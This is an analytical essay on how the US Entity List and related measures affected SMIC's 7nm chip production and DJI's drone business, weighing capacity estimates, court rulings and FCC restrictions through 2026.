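In February 2026, all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at the 7nm and 5nm level, presumably per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Nikkei's sources cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). On these numbers, phones alone could take around half of the output, leaving AI chipmakers competing for the rest. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026)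 described SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability.

Other estimates are higher. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. Capacity is the most a factory could process, so it can exceed output, but a gap this wide suggests that at least one of the figures is wrong.

The yield and cost estimates are even weaker. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres estimated that SMIC's "5 nm" process was 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. A July 2026 TMTPost column, *华为43%，寒武11%*, gave the same 40 to 50 percent for N+2 and said its yields had only just passed 50 percent in 2025. Because the range is identical for two different processes, it looks more like one old estimate being repeated than two measurements. The column also miscalculates Huawei's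 43 percent share of 70,000 wafers as 15,000, when it should be about 30,000. Yields are also hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size.

SMIC's accounts give little information about its 7nm chips. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but an analyst in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) says the chips behind its AI-related growth are mainly at 28nm and above.

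### Huawei's AI chips are a separate case

Until recently, many of Huawei's Ascend AI chips contained silicon from Taiwan. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and SemiAnalysis says this "die bank" sustained production through 2024 and 2025. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found a TSMC die. Ascend shipments from those years are therefore weak evidence about SMIC's production. SemiAnalysis says the supply violated export controls, while Fedasiuk and Torres say Huawei imported the wafers before US sanctions took effect.

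That is changing with the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC. Huawei cut the size of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI, a research group, thinks it probably did so to improve yield. With the defect rate assumed earlier, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 4 percent to 14 percent. Actual yields can be higher because factories can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but large AI chips are still much harder for SMIC to make than phone processors.

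### What the chips prove about the listing

The dates support CSIS's conclusion that the listing blocked little besides EUV. SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020 at the latest, months before BIS first restricted its suppliers. In CSIS's view, by 2021 SMIC mainly needed practice with machines it already had to make more complex 7nm chips, and an export control can't take that away. Commerce officials were right that SMIC would need American tools, since every 7nm factory in the world uses controlled US technology, but SMIC already had them.

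CSIS's account explains how SMIC could make a 7nm chip so soon better than it explains how many SMIC could make. Increasing production takes more machines, so slow licences and the later refusals for advanced sites could have seriously hindered SMIC's expansion. CSIS was also writing in 2023, just after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, when outsiders could not yet tell how quickly SMIC would expand.

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the restrictions on EUV machines worked but that the controls left a gap for DUV machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, or about 90 machines. Their account fits the use of double and quadruple patterning in the Kirin 9030, and it explains why SMIC is still refining 7nm-type processes five years after its first. But the success they describe came from the Dutch ban on EUV exports, which predates SMIC's listing.

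Their own figures also suggest that more than scanners is limiting SMIC. They estimate that the 90 machines could support several million 7nm-class wafers. Even two million a year would be more than 160,000 a month, at least eight times the output that Nikkei reported. Presumably many of the machines are making older chips, and yields and other equipment limit the rest. Multi-patterning depends on depositing and etching films as much as on printing, so a policy aimed only at lithography would miss part of the process.

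Chinese commentators say the controls sped up the switch to domestic chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers in the state-run Global Times who call the trend irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Their claim about the controls has some merit. Before 2020, Huawei could buy better chips from TSMC and had little reason to accept SMIC's yields. Afterwards it had no choice, and SMIC gained a large customer that would pay for an immature process.

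However, this demand came from the controls on Huawei, not the listing of SMIC. Beijing had also made chip self-sufficiency a priority by 2015. And the substitution is incomplete, because SMIC makes its "domestic" chips largely on foreign machines. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could produce less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm factory needs.

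Ahmad and Wagner offer the best evidence that the controls still hold SMIC back considerably. They compare SMIC's N+3, developed under export controls, with TSMC's N6, a process of similar density developed with unrestricted access to Western equipment. SMIC needed quadruple patterning for wires that TSMC could make with double patterning, and it has less room for error. The problem would get worse with a future N+4, which they expect to need quadruple patterning on metal 2 and probably on metal 1 as well. These difficulties explain why SMIC can make 7nm chips but not enough of them.

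However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from SMIC's inexperience, since SMIC was already years behind TSMC in 2020. It also can't separate the effect of the listing from that of the Dutch ban or the countrywide rules of 2022, and SMIC's lack of an EUV scanner probably accounts for much of the extra complexity. The Huawei chips are strong evidence that the listing failed to hold SMIC at 10nm, but poor evidence that export controls as a whole made no difference.

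SMIC may not remain China's only significant 7nm foundry. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, at the government's direction. Reuters' sources said Hua Hong could be making several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC's listing does not restrict what suppliers can sell to Hua Hong.

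## DJI: a stricter listing with a different result

BIS set a stricter licensing policy for DJI than for SMIC, with a presumption of denial for almost all items. Yet DJI was still the world's largest drone maker in August 2026, according to the Reuters report *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). Later measures by other US agencies did more to restrict its American business.

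### The case against DJI

BIS accused DJI and three other companies jointly, mentioning both genetic collection and surveillance, and this confused people. DroneDJ's *DJI responds (again) to Entity List status* (2020) read the genetic claim as one against DJI and found it far-fetched. The genetic claim was more likely aimed at AGCU Scientech, which makes forensic DNA kits, and the surveillance claim at DJI.

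The public evidence came mainly from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Tech Brew (2020) cited a Bloomberg report that DJI had provided drones to the Chinese government to monitor detention camps there. An analyst quoted in Drone News Africa's *One last kick in the teeth for DJI from 2020* thought DJI's alleged ties to Xinjiang's security services were the likely reason for the listing. In December 2021 the Treasury Department was more specific, saying DJI had provided drones to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which used them to watch Uyghurs.

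The human rights charge surprised the drone industry, which had expected any action against DJI to be about data security. Earlier in 2020, the Interior Department had halted its drone programme over cybersecurity concerns about its Chinese-made fleet.

In its first reply, on the day of the listing, DJI said that it was disappointed and that Americans could continue to buy and use its products, but it did not address the accusation. Four days later it said it had "done nothing to justify being placed on the Entity List". DroneDJ had hoped for a more direct denial, and speculated that DJI held back because Beijing might object to a Chinese company discussing abuses that the government says do not exist.

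Authorities in Xinjiang reportedly used DJI drones for surveillance. But the drones are mass-market products, and the reports do not establish whether DJI knew how the authorities would use them. BIS did not address that question in the rule. It needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that DJI was involved, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

### What the listing did in law

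The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Commerce Bans Exports to Dozens of Companies, Including Chinese Semiconductor, Drone Manufacturers* (2020) that the licence requirement extended to common, off-the-shelf electronic components and to "EAR99" items. EAR99 is the category for goods subject to the EAR but too ordinary to have their own entry on the control list. An American company therefore had to apply for a licence to ship DJI a box of one-dollar connectors, and expect a refusal. The same box would have got case-by-case review if bound for SMIC. DJI's one exception, for items needed against infectious disease, is of little use to a drone maker.

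As with SMIC's tools, the EAR did not cover foreign-made parts if their controlled US content was low enough. BIS had also cut Huawei off from TSMC with special controls that it did not extend to DJI, so foreign foundries had more freedom to make chips for DJI than for Huawei.

DJI was right that its American customers could carry on as before. They could still buy, import and fly its drones, because a listing does not restrict what the listed company sells. But an owner would have needed a licence to send a broken drone from the United States to DJI in China.

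### Parts, products and market share after 2020

Tech Brew wrote that removing American hardware from DJI's supply chain "could send it into a tailspin". Outsiders had little basis for predicting the effect. Nation Thailand's *U.S. bans technology exports to Chinese semiconductor and drone companies* (2020) reported that it was unclear how much US technology DJI used in its drones.

DJI's business did not collapse after the listing. The company launched the Mavic 3 in November 2021, eleven months later, and the Mavic 4 Pro in May 2025. At the time of the listing, it had about 77 percent of US consumer drone sales, according to Tech Brew. In the appeals court opinion *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) cited testimony from February 2025 that DJI held 90 percent of the global consumer market and nearly 70 percent of the whole drone sector.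 These figures rule out a collapse, but they cannot show that DJI's share rose, because the earlier figure is for the United States and the later ones are for the world.

DJI's survival is significant because a drone maker should feel a cut-off sooner than a chip foundry. SMIC could keep running the machines it had bought before the listing, while DJI needs new parts for every drone it builds. A stockpile might have lasted a year or two but hardly five, so DJI must have kept finding parts that worked.

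It is harder to say where the parts came from. DJI could have switched to Chinese or other foreign suppliers, or bought parts that American companies made abroad and that fell outside the EAR. Some suppliers may have received licences despite the presumption of denial, and some parts may have reached DJI illegally through distributors. The licence figures released in 2021 do not help, since they covered suppliers of Huawei and SMIC.

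DJI's Mavic 2 Enterprise Dual, released in 2018, had a thermal sensor made by FLIR, an American company. DJI brought out new thermal models after the listing, including the Mavic 3T in 2022, so it presumably found another source for the sensors.

Most drone parts are easier to replace than chipmaking tools. Batteries, motors, cameras and radio chips have many makers, several of them in China, and phones and other electronics use similar parts. If DJI loses a supplier, it can redesign a circuit board for its next model. Its drones also don't need the best available chips to fly well. SMIC has no alternative supplier for EUV scanners, which only ASML sells, and it needs very precise machines to make 7nm chips at all.

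The listing may still have hurt DJI. Substitute parts could have been more expensive or worse, and redesigning products takes engineers' time. A company with 90 percent of a market can absorb such setbacks without losing its lead, so its market share is a poor measure of the harm.

### The measures that reached investors, government buyers and new models

Since 2020, three other parts of the US government have acted against DJI under separate laws.

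| Measure | First applied to DJI | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | December 2020 | What suppliers may send to DJI |
| Treasury investment list | December 2021 | Americans' trading in DJI's public securities |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | October 2022 | Business with the Defense Department and some other agencies |
| Federal Communications Commission's Covered List | December 2025 | US approval of new models |

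The Treasury measure had little immediate effect because DJI is privately held. It mainly made a future stock market listing less attractive, since Americans would not be able to buy shares.

#### The Pentagon list

The Pentagon's list covers companies it says have ties to China's military, a different accusation from the one BIS made. At first, being listed mainly affected a company's reputation, but Congress added restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Listed companies cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, or receive certain Energy Department money. Starting in 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy their products through third parties.

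DJI asked to be removed from the Pentagon's list, was refused, and sued in October 2024. A district judge ruled against it in September 2025. On 14 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of that ruling but sent one issue back.

The Pentagon's unclassified evidence was that a Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The agency granted the status in December 2020, the month BIS listed DJI. DJI said it had never received assistance through this status, and that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell also had it but were not on the Pentagon's list. The court accepted the Pentagon's inference that DJI was receiving the benefits, and found that the Pentagon had not needed to investigate the other companies first.

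The status is weak evidence of military work, because 1,636 organisations had it. But a company legally counts as a "military-civil fusion contributor" if it knowingly receives certain kinds of state assistance, and courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on the facts.

DJI won on a narrower point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district judge relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the report, but the appeals court ruled that a judge may not supply an agency's reasons for it. The lower court can now examine the classified version.

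DJI's commercial success counted against it in the same case. DJI argued that the Pentagon had damaged its reputation without advance notice. To win on that ground, it had to show that the listing broadly shut it out of its business. It pointed to two large customers that had stopped buying and to states that had banned their agencies from using its drones. The court compared this with an earlier case about a dairy company that depended almost entirely on government contracts, and found that DJI's losses fell "well short".

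The ruling left DJI on the list. The Pentagon had published a new version in June 2026 with further reasons for listing DJI, including a claim that it is directly affiliated with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. The appeals court did not decide whether the new reasons were sound.

#### The Federal Communications Commission's ban on new models

Almost every product that gives off radio signals, including drones, needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC cannot approve new equipment on its Covered List, which identifies communications equipment that national security officials or Congress consider an unacceptable risk. This restriction mattered far more to DJI's American customers than the Entity List did.

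A defence law passed in December 2024 gave national security officials a year to decide whether DJI's equipment belonged on the FCC's list. DJI wrote to five agencies during 2025 asking them to examine its products, but none started a review, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, a group of officials convened by the White House issued a much broader finding that covered all foreign-made drones and their critical components, and specifically included DJI's communications and video equipment. FCC staff updated the list the next day.

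The FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes the officials' finding that foreign-made drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations" over US territory. The officials were judging what a foreign maker could do, and they did not need proof that DJI had done any of it.

The ban applied to new models. Tom's Hardware reported that DJI could still sell models the FCC had already approved. Without new approvals, DJI's US range will become outdated while its customers in other countries get newer drones.

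In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the decision, and in February it went to the federal appeals court for the western states. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. The FCC replied that the lawsuit was premature because it had not finished reconsidering the decision and the full commission had not yet ruled on what its staff had decided.

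In May, DJI met FCC lawyers to discuss a security assessment of two of its drone systems by the firm OnDefend. The FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026) gave the public until 28 August to respond.

In June the FCC loosened the ban to allow imports of new toy drones, after the Pentagon concluded that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" posed no national security risk (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). In July it announced plans to tighten the ban by acting against companies suspected of selling DJI products under their own brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*).

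A proposal in August went further and would ban DJI models that the FCC had already approved if they had thermal cameras, aerosol systems or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light (Popa 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The FCC calls such features "military-grade". Timm (2026), in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, objects that thermal cameras are among the most useful tools for search and rescue, firefighting and inspecting buildings. A camera can be both military-grade and useful for this work, so the label alone does not show that a ban would do more good than harm.

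Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* of 27 October 2026 said permanent rules for already approved equipment were still pending. On 1 December, Timm still described the military-grade rules as proposed.
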